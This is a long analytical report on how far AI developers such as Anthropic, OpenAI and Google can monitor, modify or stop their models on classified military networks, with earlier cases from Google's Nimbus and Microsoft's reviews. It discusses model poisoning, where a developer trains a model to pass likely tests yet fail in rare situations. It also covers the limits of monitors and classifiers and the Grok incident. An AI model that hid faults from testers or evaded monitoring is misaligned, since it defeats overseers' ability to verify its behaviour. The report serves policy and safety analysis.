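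The documents show what Google expected and agreed to set up, but not how many people joined the team, what Israel told them, or whether they ever learned something that Google's safety or human rights staff needed to know. Google has long said that Nimbus is not meant for classified or highly sensitive work, or for military work connected with weapons or intelligence. The internal reports partly support this. They describe unclassified work for the Ministry of Defence and for Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, and assign classified work to a separate contract code-named Natrolite. Google did not respond to The Intercept's question about its role in Natrolite.

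A classified team can exist on an unclassified contract. Judging by the drills, the team's members may have been learning about threats to the data centres, not about what the army was doing with its data. That would be a fairly ordinary use of clearances, but Google's management would still be unable to check what the team knew, and would have to trust the team or the Israeli government to tell it if something was wrong.

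Most of the limits on what Google could see had little to do with clearances. The first report predicted "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the software and noted that Google could not restrict which services or information the government moved to its cloud. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google hired to assess the deal, recommended withholding AI and machine learning from the Israeli military. According to The Intercept, the Ministry of Defence nevertheless had access to Google's full range of AI tools by 2022. The second report said that any conflict between Google's terms and the government's requirements would be settled in the government's favour, and that Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years. Even if every member of the Classified Team had been free to talk, Google would have had little power to act on what they said.

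### Microsoft's two reviews

Microsoft's case is better evidence of what headquarters can learn, because the company investigated the same customer twice. It sells software, cloud computing and AI services to Israel's Ministry of Defence. In May 2025, after employees protested, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found "no evidence to date" that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's Azure cloud platform or AI to target or harm people in Gaza. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. The company acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

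On 6 August the Guardian, working with two Israeli outlets, published a more precise allegation, that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Azure to store huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. According to Arab News, the unit's leaders aimed to record a million calls an hour, and sources from the unit said that some of the information had helped identify targets for air strikes. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* repeats the Guardian's claims that the unit had a separate area of Azure and that Microsoft asked its engineers not to mention the unit by name.

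The Guardian then reported, citing anonymous sources, that senior Microsoft executives feared some of the company's staff in Israel had hidden important details. The May findings had apparently relied on assurances from these staff, according to Arab News. Leaked documents identified several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 and had posted online that they had served in it or were reservists. Past service in the unit is a reason to ask about an employee's loyalties, but it doesn't prove that the employee lied.

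Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August, led by the law firm Covington & Burling (Davies and Abraham, 2025, *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure*). On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's reporting, including Israel's defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled specific storage and AI services used by a unit of the ministry. Smith did not confirm that the recordings existed or that anyone had used them to choose targets, and the investigators never looked at the stored data.

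Microsoft's privacy commitments to customers can only partly explain why the first review missed this. Smith said that they prevented the company from accessing information that the Guardian's sources had. But the second review kept the same commitments and relied on Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. At least some of the evidence was therefore in records that the company could read without seeing customer data and, as far as is known, without any clearance. The limits that Microsoft had acknowledged in May do not explain the failure, since the Dutch storage was on Microsoft's own cloud.

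The simplest explanation is that the second team had a named unit, a type of data and a location to look for, while the first had asked broadly about harm in Gaza. Incomplete answers from local staff may also have misled the first team. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, had left after an investigation into whether local management had been fully open about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Several managers responsible for governance also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the Israeli office. Microsoft declined to respond to the report.

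If employees did hold something back, clearance rules may have forbidden them to speak, or they may have felt loyal to their old unit or wanted to protect a valuable customer. Globes describes Haimovich as a prominent salesman to government, appointed partly to keep such business. Neither Globes nor the Guardian's August reporting, as Arab News relays it, blames clearance rules, and Microsoft has not said that the rules caused its first review to miss anything.

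In June 2026 Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* promised a closer look at how the company manages security clearances "in certain countries", and changes to help employees understand how to handle clearance requirements in their work. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, described these as changes to how Microsoft oversees employees who hold clearances from foreign governments. The promise appears in a list of improvements that drew on Covington's suggestions after its investigation. It is reasonable to infer that somebody in the process saw clearances as a problem, but the summary does not identify an employee, a country or an occasion when they caused difficulty. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* points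 out that the summary also omits the departures at Microsoft Israel.

Two of the other measures could help whether or not clearances were to blame. Microsoft plans to repeat its reviews when a project's scope changes or outside events intervene, which might catch a use not in the original contract. Employees can also report concerns anonymously through a channel called Trusted Technology Review, although anonymity would not free someone with an Israeli clearance from their duty of secrecy.

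Microsoft says it will keep obeying clearance laws in every country where it works, so it cannot order employees to tell investigators in the United States what a foreign government has forbidden them to reveal. But it could instruct them never to give an assurance they know is incomplete. If local law allows an employee to reply "I can't discuss that", the investigators would at least know which part of their review was unfinished.

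## What a developer can see once its model runs on a classified network

A developer whose model runs on an American classified network may have little evidence of how it is used, because the prompts and answers stay on machines that the developer's staff usually cannot reach. When Microsoft investigated the Israeli military's use of its cloud, it could at least search its own invoices and emails. A developer's contract with the Pentagon largely determines whether it can observe how people use the model, change how it behaves, or shut it off. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over permitted uses and became a dispute about these powers.

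### Anthropic's sworn account

On 22 April 2026 Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington that it could not see Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it, and had no technical means of controlling it and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). Newsday reported that the company was partly answering questions from the judges. The fullest evidence comes from sworn declarations by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, in a parallel case in California. He wrote in March that the company had "never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working", as quoted in *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026).

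The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later summarised a more detailed declaration, according to which Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts. The government version of Claude includes a monitor that records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, which are some of the information a safety team would most want. The monitor cannot block anything or affect the model, whereas safeguards in the commercial version can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity. The court did not say whether anyone at the Pentagon reads the scores.

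Anthropic also cannot shut down a deployed model, and the Pentagon may decline any replacement Anthropic offers. Claude keeps the refusals it learned in training when it runs on the classified network, but it also keeps any faults that Anthropic discovers later.

Anthropic was accused of planning sabotage, so it had a motive to argue that it had no means to commit it. But Ramasamy was under oath, the government did not rebut him, and its lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

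Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Its two remaining bans, on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or see directly whether the Pentagon obeyed them. The company claimed in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that, to the best of its knowledge, the bans had not affected a single government mission, but it could know only about missions that someone had told it about.

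Anthropic knew the general categories of use, and in February 2026 it listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among them. But The Intercept noted that Amodei said he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part in the strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. His answer fits Ramasamy's account, but it does not show whether Claude helped to choose the target. If a fault in the model did contribute to the strike, Amodei had not heard about it, and Anthropic may never have had the chance to look for the cause.

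A developer can still ask its business partners how its model is being used. An unnamed Anthropic executive once questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a Pentagon software supplier. The court could not tell whether the executive was worried about reliability, law or ethics. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use, and Anthropic did nothing to stop it. Under Secretary Michael still cited the episode as a reason to distrust the company, so other developers have a reason not to ask such questions.

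### The Pentagon's fear of a vendor's veto

Michael set out the government's case in a four-page memorandum of 2 March 2026. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it believed the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's limits. This would worry a commander, because a unit that plans an attack around a tool and loses it halfway through may be worse off than one that never had it.

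Michael also said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and described the call as part of an offer to allow exceptions. But even if well meant, such an offer would be hard to use, because officers might have to tell a company about a secret operation to ask permission, then wait for an answer while the operation was under way.

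The Pentagon also argues from principle. Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders on 24 February that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Amodei accepted two days later that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a company is free to criticise the government and decline its business, but creates "operational uncertainty" if it reserves control over lawful uses of a product on which missions depend. Joel Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the Trump administration, and filed a brief supporting the government. His argument would apply even to a company acting in good faith, since its veto would still make planning harder.

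The government's technical case changed within weeks. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration on 24 March, after Ramasamy's denial, Michael dropped this claim and discussed only the danger from updates. Government lawyers later called the threat "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly train a harmful behaviour into a new version before delivering it.

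Poisoning is harder to rule out than a remote switch because it needs no connection to the classified network. In theory, a developer could train a model to answer well on the questions a tester is likely to ask and badly in some rare situation. The California court replied that the Pentagon tests each version on the scenarios in which it intends to use the model, and decides when to install it. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a planted fault, and it did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's existing technology had found one.

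That reply is not entirely satisfying, since a competent saboteur would design the fault to evade the tests. The court made a stronger point when it said that every opaque AI model carries the same risk, which the government conceded. This is a good reason to test all suppliers' models harder, but not to single out the supplier that argued with the Pentagon in public. Michael's conduct is also hard to reconcile with his warning. On 4 March, two days after he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

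### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. The statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. Lin read this to mean covert acts, not open disagreement about a contract. She also found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had not properly considered milder measures.

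Her ruling also covered Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with the company. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier, and Anthropic had told the Washington court that it never disputed this.

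The second designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to it go directly to the appeals court in Washington. On 8 April three judges there refused to suspend it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. On 25 September two of the three upheld the designation, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for its view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk covered by the statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

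The two courts applied different statutes and also gave different weight to officials' distrust. Lin wanted a specific reason to expect sabotage, while the Washington majority thought it was the Secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude under the second designation, even though Lin struck down the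 first. Neither ruling gives a developer a right to see how the military uses its model, and Anthropic did not claim one.

### OpenAI's safety software

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. The next day, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI claimed that the agreement had more safeguards than any earlier classified deal, including Anthropic's. It argued that other developers had relied mainly on usage policies, whereas OpenAI would keep technical controls. Ramasamy's evidence about the limits of Anthropic's policy supports OpenAI's description of other developers.

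OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other equipment in the field. The company runs them with what it calls a safety stack, which includes classifiers (programs that sort requests or answers into acceptable and suspect). OpenAI claims full discretion over this software and says that running and updating it will let the company "independently verify" that nobody crosses its three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. Engineers with clearances help the military use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it.

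If this account is accurate, OpenAI can update the filters on a running system and so change what the system will do during an operation. That is a version of the power Michael feared Anthropic having. The contract may restrict updates in ways that neither side has published. If it doesn't, the Pentagon was willing to give OpenAI technical control while describing Anthropic's supposed control as a threat to national security.

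The promise of cleared researchers "in the loop" is hard to assess because OpenAI's announcement does not give their number or describe what they may read. They could be reading suspicious prompts every day or attending a meeting every few months. The secrecy rules would also limit what they could read and whom they could tell. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal message published by The Information, a technology news site. He was not a neutral judge, since he wrote the message hours after the Pentagon had dropped his company and turned to its main rival.

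OpenAI published some of the contract's wording, which is looser than the company's red lines. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The contract bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where a law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon cannot loosen the limits by changing its policy later.

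The company also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon, which a cloud-only deal rules out. This is true of a drone that has to keep working after it loses its connection. The argument is less convincing for a weapon that stays connected, because a model in a distant data centre could select the target. Preventing that would depend on the contract, the classifiers or the staff.

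On 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording on surveillance, which says the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The restriction on agencies is easier to check because it depends on who has an account. The ban on intentional surveillance depends on the user's purpose, which may not appear in a prompt.

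The terms that might show how OpenAI checks any of this are secret. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers through its lawsuit, including the amendment of 27 February, but the government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. That section might give OpenAI a right to inspect logs, which would support the company's account. It might equally describe how the Pentagon supervises the system and OpenAI's own engineers. OpenAI told The Intercept that the signed agreement includes its restrictions on what the Pentagon may do, but that does not explain how anyone would find out if the Pentagon broke them.

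The Google and xAI papers released by September contain no section on oversight, but they come from the prototype deals of July 2025 and later changes to them. The Intercept was still waiting for the two companies' contracts for classified networks, which may have such a section.

All four of those earlier deals, including Anthropic's, provide for the exchange of information. The Pentagon may give the companies test data for military tasks and briefings on missions and threats, and the companies forecast the risks of their own future models. A developer could learn a good deal from such a briefing, including how the military expects to use its model. But the Pentagon chooses what to put in it, and a briefing on planned uses can't replace a record of actual ones. Khlaaf, who once worked as a safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the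 risks of their own products. Her criticism would apply to OpenAI's monitoring too, because OpenAI would lose a customer if it acted on a breach it found.

### Google's terms and its employees' letter

Google's agreement is known mainly through a report by The Information. According to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, the contract says the system is "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control", and should not be used for either. This wording is closer to an expectation than a prohibition, and it does not specify who decides what oversight is appropriate.

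Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told ClearanceJobs that Google cannot veto the government's uses and cannot see what happens on the classified network. Krell was commenting as an outsider, and Google has not confirmed his description. Google said only that it provides access to its commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure", under standard industry terms. This doesn't establish whether Google can see how the models are used, because it could own the computers without its safety staff being able to read what passes through them.

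Some Google employees had already reached the same conclusion as Krell. Hundreds of the company's AI researchers signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports more than 580 signatories from across the company, including over 20 directors and vice presidents. A third of the signatories asked to stay anonymous because they feared retaliation.

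The signatories argued that refusing all classified work was "the only way to guarantee" that Google had no part in harmful uses, which might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Their reasoning starts from the fact that a classified system has no connection to Google's own computers, so Google cannot monitor the questions and answers as it could with an ordinary customer. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind who signed, said that management had mainly responded by encouraging staff to trust it to sign good contracts. She was particularly worried about AI agents, which act more independently than a chatbot and would leave Google with even less control.

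The letter is right that a developer cannot guarantee what happens on a network it cannot see, but a separate network rules out only remote monitoring. OpenAI plans to put cleared staff and safety software inside the network, which would give it some knowledge of what happens there if the plan works as the company describes. Nobody has reported a similar plan at Google. The signatories might still object that a few colleagues bound to secrecy would do little for everyone else at the company.

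The letter did not change Google's decision. The Pentagon announced its classified deal with Google in 2026, four days after news of the letter broke. In 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, at least 12 resigned, and Google let the contract expire.

The table shows how the arrangements differ, as far as public evidence allows.

| Developer | Can observe | Can change | Can stop | Quality of the evidence |
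|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No prompts or risk scores | Nothing after delivery, except by offering a new model | Nothing by technical means | Sworn declarations that the government did not rebut |
| OpenAI | Whatever its classifiers detect and its cleared staff may read | Its safety software | Requests that its safeguards refuse; it can also end the contract after a breach | The company's own announcement; the government has blacked out the oversight terms |
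| Google | Probably very little | Unclear | Reportedly no veto over lawful uses | Press reports and outside commentators |
| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No classified-network contract released by September 2026 |

### Checking a limit without controlling the customer

A developer has good reason to want evidence of how its model is used, as well as a promise. Anthropic based its ban on lethal autonomous warfare partly on what it knew about Claude's failures, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company was not second-guessing the military's expertise. If the Pentagon ignores a warning about such failures, the developer may be the first to recognise the resulting error, but only if somebody shows it the error. A right to end the contract after a breach is also of little use to a company that cannot detect the breach.

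Software alone would not solve this, because somebody would have to read its alerts to tell which were real violations. Suppose soldiers and analysts send a million prompts in a month, and 100 of them break a limit. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags one harmless prompt in a thousand would produce about 1,090 alerts, of which only 90, or about 8 per cent, would be real violations.

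A developer's reviewer would also need context that is not in the prompt. A request to summarise a week of phone records may be lawful if the callers are foreign soldiers but forbidden if they are Americans. A request to rank ten vehicles by threat looks the same whether an officer will study the answer or a drone will act on it. The reviewer would therefore need access to details of the operation, and would become one more person who could leak them.

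In principle, the Pentagon could let a developer see past uses of its model without letting it interrupt current ones. A reviewer reading last month's records cannot switch anything off in the middle of a battle, so this would address Michael's original fear, but not the wider objection to vendors' influence. A company that dislikes what it reads can refuse to supply its next model, end the contract or lobby Congress, and officials who know this may feel that a supplier is supervising them.

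The developers would reply that a supplier of aircraft engines can also decline the next order, yet the air force still tells it when an engine fails. The comparison fits faults better than it fits uses the developer objects to on moral grounds, because the government does not need a company's engineers to decide whether a lawful operation is right. A developer that asked only for reports of malfunctions would have a stronger claim than one that wanted to police every use, although the same record may reveal both the malfunction and the use.

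With a limited right of this kind, a cleared Anthropic employee could have examined old records after the strike on the Iranian school, and might have found out whether Claude had helped to select the target and, if so, what it got wrong. The employee could not have prevented the deaths, and the secrecy rules might still have forbidden them to tell Amodei what they found.

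## Changing a model's behaviour under classification

An investigator reviewing records after a mistaken strike also needs to know how the system was configured that day. Its instructions may have changed the week before, or somebody may have connected a new database. The people who tested the system before delivery need the same information to tell whether their results still apply.

### Five ways to alter a delivered system

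A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. Fine-tuning produces a new file. The other common changes leave the weights as they are. An administrator can rewrite the system instructions or adjust the filters, a programmer can give the model a new tool, and whoever maintains the system's document library can add or remove documents. The software searches this library for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question, a technique called retrieval.

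The records in the table are those that ordinary software practice leaves behind. A particular classified programme may keep more or fewer.

| Change | Who can make it on a classified network | Record it normally leaves | Would the original reviewers learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Whoever holds the weights and has the right to train them | A new weights file, the training examples and a log | The developer's reviewers, if the developer does the work |
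| System instructions | Integrator or government administrators | An edited text file, and earlier versions if anyone saves them | Probably not |
| Filters | Whoever runs them, which varies by contract | A new setting or software version | Depends on the contract |
| Tools | Integrator or government | A software release and new access permissions | Security officials probably would; behavioural testers might not |
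| Retrieved data | The military unit or the library's managers | Database logs, perhaps with many entries a day | Hardly ever |

A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights would expose fine-tuning but none of the other changes.

System instructions are the easiest to underestimate, because a few sentences can greatly change a model's behaviour. In July 2025 xAI's Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's safety engineer, told DefenseScoop that new system instructions from xAI's own team caused this. Grok was posting on a public social network, so thousands of people saw the results almost at once. On a classified network only cleared users would see them, and they might not know that the instructions had changed. The developer might not know either, because an integrator can edit the instructions on a classified network.

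Ordinary users usually have less power than administrators. In September 2026 an unnamed official told Vincent that users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, could not connect other software or build AI agents. The Pentagon wants this to change. It had been training sailors to build agents in July, and one priority project in its January strategy would use agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks.

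### Who has the right to change a model

The Pentagon needs a model's weights or the developer's help to fine-tune it. Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, told DefenseScoop that sharing the weights would be "a big deal" because the government could then do far more than query the model. An Anthropic official said the company does not share them. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not answer DefenseScoop's questions.

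Some developers publish the weights of certain models for anyone to download and retrain. EdgeRunner AI, which builds AI for the military, made one of its models by fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published. A government laboratory could do the same on a classified network, and OpenAI would have no reason to hear about it.

Whether the Pentagon can change a closed model depends partly on intellectual property rights. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes August 2025 guidance that told Pentagon contracting officers how to obtain the rights to modify and upgrade AI systems, possibly without the original contractor, depending on what they negotiated. The Pentagon had learned from experience with aircraft. A 2006 government audit found that the armed services lacked technical data rights for the C-17, the F-22 and other equipment, which limited their options for maintaining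 it. A manufacturer that controls the data can also set its own price for upgrades.

This is a strong argument for letting the military repair what it has bought. It applies less well to safety, because a technician with the drawings for an aircraft part can usually work out what the part does, and nobody can do that with a file of weights. The file also doesn't include the developer's knowledge of how it trained the model and how earlier versions failed, so a government that modifies the model without the developer has to work without that knowledge.

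Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026, which introduced the "any lawful use" clause, also pressed for faster changes, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). It told the department's AI office to get the latest models to users within 30 days of their public release and to make this a main criterion for buying them. Managers must design systems so that another company can add or replace parts "without prime contractor support". The memorandum lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and it created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

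The board does not have to waive tests, and Congress could protect them by writing them into law. Moving quickly can also improve safety, since a newer model may fix faults in the old one. But if an integrator swaps the model every few months and a different company adds tools between swaps, the original reviewers will soon be answerable for a system they have never examined.

### Training on classified data

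Until 2026, as far as is publicly known, commercial language models could process classified documents but were not trained on them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises a March report by MIT Technology Review, based on an unnamed defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing such training. A copy of a company's model would be placed in an accredited data centre and trained there on classified material, perhaps surveillance reports or battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon intended first to test how well models performed after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

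By early December 2026, neither the Pentagon nor a developer had announced that classified training of this kind had begun. The Pentagon may have started without announcing it, or may still be testing with satellite images. Facilities that could support such training are growing. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports a plan to run CoreWeave's cloud computers inside data centres approved for secret work, though these could equally be used to run finished models. The unclassified military version of ChatGPT, which became available on GenAI.mil in August, keeps users' data within its own environment and does not train on it, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

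The plan matters for safety review because it could make the model itself classified. The Obama administration's 2009 order does not mention weights, but its rule about carrying over classification markings could cover them, since weights may contain classified information that nobody can read directly. Users can sometimes prompt a model to repeat parts of its training data. Khlaaf warned in 2025 that if the military fine-tuned commercial models on critical data, unapproved people might recover the data by studying the models' answers.

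Under the "no write down" rule, one training document's label could spread to the whole model, because the training program writes the weights while it has the training documents open. If the training documents have levels l₁ to lₙ and compartments c₁ to cₙ, the weights need a level of at least max(l₁, …, lₙ) and all the compartments in c₁ ∪ … ∪ cₙ. For example, if 9,999 of 10,000 training documents are Secret with no compartment, and the last is Top Secret and in the Sensors compartment, the whole model is Top Secret and in the Sensors compartment.

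Bell's exemption for "trustworthy" programs would hardly apply, because training works by mixing its sources together. Officials could instead try to show that users cannot extract anything secret from the finished model, but a failed extraction attempt shows only that one method did not work, so a cautious official would keep the higher label.

The model's answers to test questions would need the same classification label as the model until somebody had checked them, because any answer might repeat a secret. The questions might be secret too if they came from real operations. In the earlier example, the developer's safety lead had a Secret clearance and no compartments. The lead could no longer open the weights of the model they were answerable for, or read its raw answers to their own unclassified questions. They might still find and correct a fault in the original commercial model, but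 somebody with access would have to repeat the correction on the classified copy and check that it had worked.

### Secrets that cross compartments

Classified training also puts secrecy at risk, which has probably attracted more attention than the risk to safety review. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, that a model given too little information cannot do its job, while one given enough "knows too much".

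Brian Raymond, another former CIA analyst, gave the example of a colleague who works on Iraq. The colleague has no need to know about agents in China and cannot open the files about them. If both analysts use a model trained on everything, the Iraq analyst could ask it for the agents' real names. A computer can check a person's clearance before it opens a document, but it cannot do the same for one fact among billions of weights. The agency could tell the model not to answer, but keeping the secret would then depend on the model refusing.

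Retrieval avoids this by keeping secrets out of the weights. In the systems German describes, when the Iraq analyst asks a question, the software searches a library of only the documents she may read. It passes the relevant ones to a commercial model on a secure server, and the model uses them to answer. If she asks about China, the search finds nothing. Raymond's company, Unstructured, prepares documents for such libraries, so he has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of training. But the access control he describes is sound as long as somebody keeps the libraries separated.

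Retrieval greatly helps safety reviewers because the model can stay unclassified, so its developer can keep testing an identical copy. But the developer will not know what is in the library, and a model that is reliable with clean text may do badly with smudged field notes or contradictory reports. Many of these systems also delete the questions and answers at the end of a session, which prevents a leak but may destroy evidence that an investigator would need after an accident, unless the operator keeps a separate log.

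Another way to respect compartments would be to train a separate model for each set of users. With ten compartments, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations of one or more. Only some would match real groups of staff, but each model in use would need its own tests, run by people with access to all its training data.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

Most commercial models refuse some requests, and a military customer will want fewer refusals. The clearest evidence that the Pentagon put this into contract language is the disputed document that The Intercept obtained, labelled P00003, which expands OpenAI's prototype deal of July 2025. Its deliverables include a task headed "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The document defines these as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates", but does not explain which requests they should stop refusing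 or how few refusals would count as minimal.

OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the clause is in force. OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon proposed the wording and the company rejected it.

The government's handling of the document made the denials harder to accept. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts and had told the Pentagon to leave out drafts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government signed an agreement on 6 February 2026 accepting the contents of an expanded P00003. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon at first confirmed to The Intercept that the version with the clause was final. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed time to investigate. Days after that, the lawyer wrote that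 the version was not final and that the right one would follow, but gave no firm date. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, promised to explain the mistake and then stopped replying.

The 27 February amendment, which took OpenAI's models onto classified networks, keeps the same heading about mission models, but the government has blacked out everything beneath it.

OpenAI says it rejected the clause's wording, which implies that the Pentagon wanted it. The final text more likely than not omits the phrase, because OpenAI's denial is specific and the signed contract would disprove it if it were false. But a contract can provide for a more compliant model in other words, and the surviving heading shows that OpenAI still has a task to "refine" models for the Pentagon. According to The Intercept, the 2025 deals with all four companies had the same general aim and shared language about "iterative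 refinement" of models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

Khlaaf thought that "minimal refusal" probably meant a model with few safeguards or none. OpenAI said in February that it would not supply models with their "guardrails off", and that it was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. It could keep that promise and still supply a model that refuses much less often than the public version. Such a model might, for example, tell a soldier who has to find roadside bombs how a terrorist group builds them, but refuse to help anyone plan surveillance of Americans. The public cannot see the training and test results that would show whether OpenAI has built such a model and how well it distinguishes between the two requests. This is partly for commercial reasons, as the government cited corporate confidentiality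 as well as military secrecy when it withheld descriptions of later deliverables.

### Google's promise to adjust its filters

Google's contract for classified networks requires the company to help adjust its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Information first reported the term, and neither party has published the contract. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasted this requirement with OpenAI's claim to full discretion over its own safety software.

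Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He wrote that Google "commits to modify safety filters at government request" while admitting that it cannot veto how the government uses the model, and he called this shameful (Fortune, 2026).

Turner's objection is about control, but the term has one advantage for the access gap. If Google has to help change a filter, at least one person at Google will know about it, whereas an integrator that changed the filter alone might tell nobody. However, that person may be a cleared engineer who cannot explain the request to the safety team. The request itself could reveal a secret. For example, an order to stop blocking questions about a particular nerve agent would suggest that somebody expects to encounter it. Google could in principle tell its safety staff that a filter had changed without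 telling them why. There is no public information on whether it has a procedure for this, or whether the government has yet requested a change.

### Why an earlier test may no longer hold

Suppose testers put 3,000 prompts to a model and get no dangerous answers. If the model's true rate of dangerous answers were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This drops below 5 per cent once p is more than about one in a thousand, so the testers can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. That conclusion holds only if the system in use is the one they tested and users' prompts resemble theirs. Fine-tuning or new instructions change the system, and a new military use changes the prompts even if the software stays the same. After either change, the test results no longer put any limit on the rate of dangerous answers.

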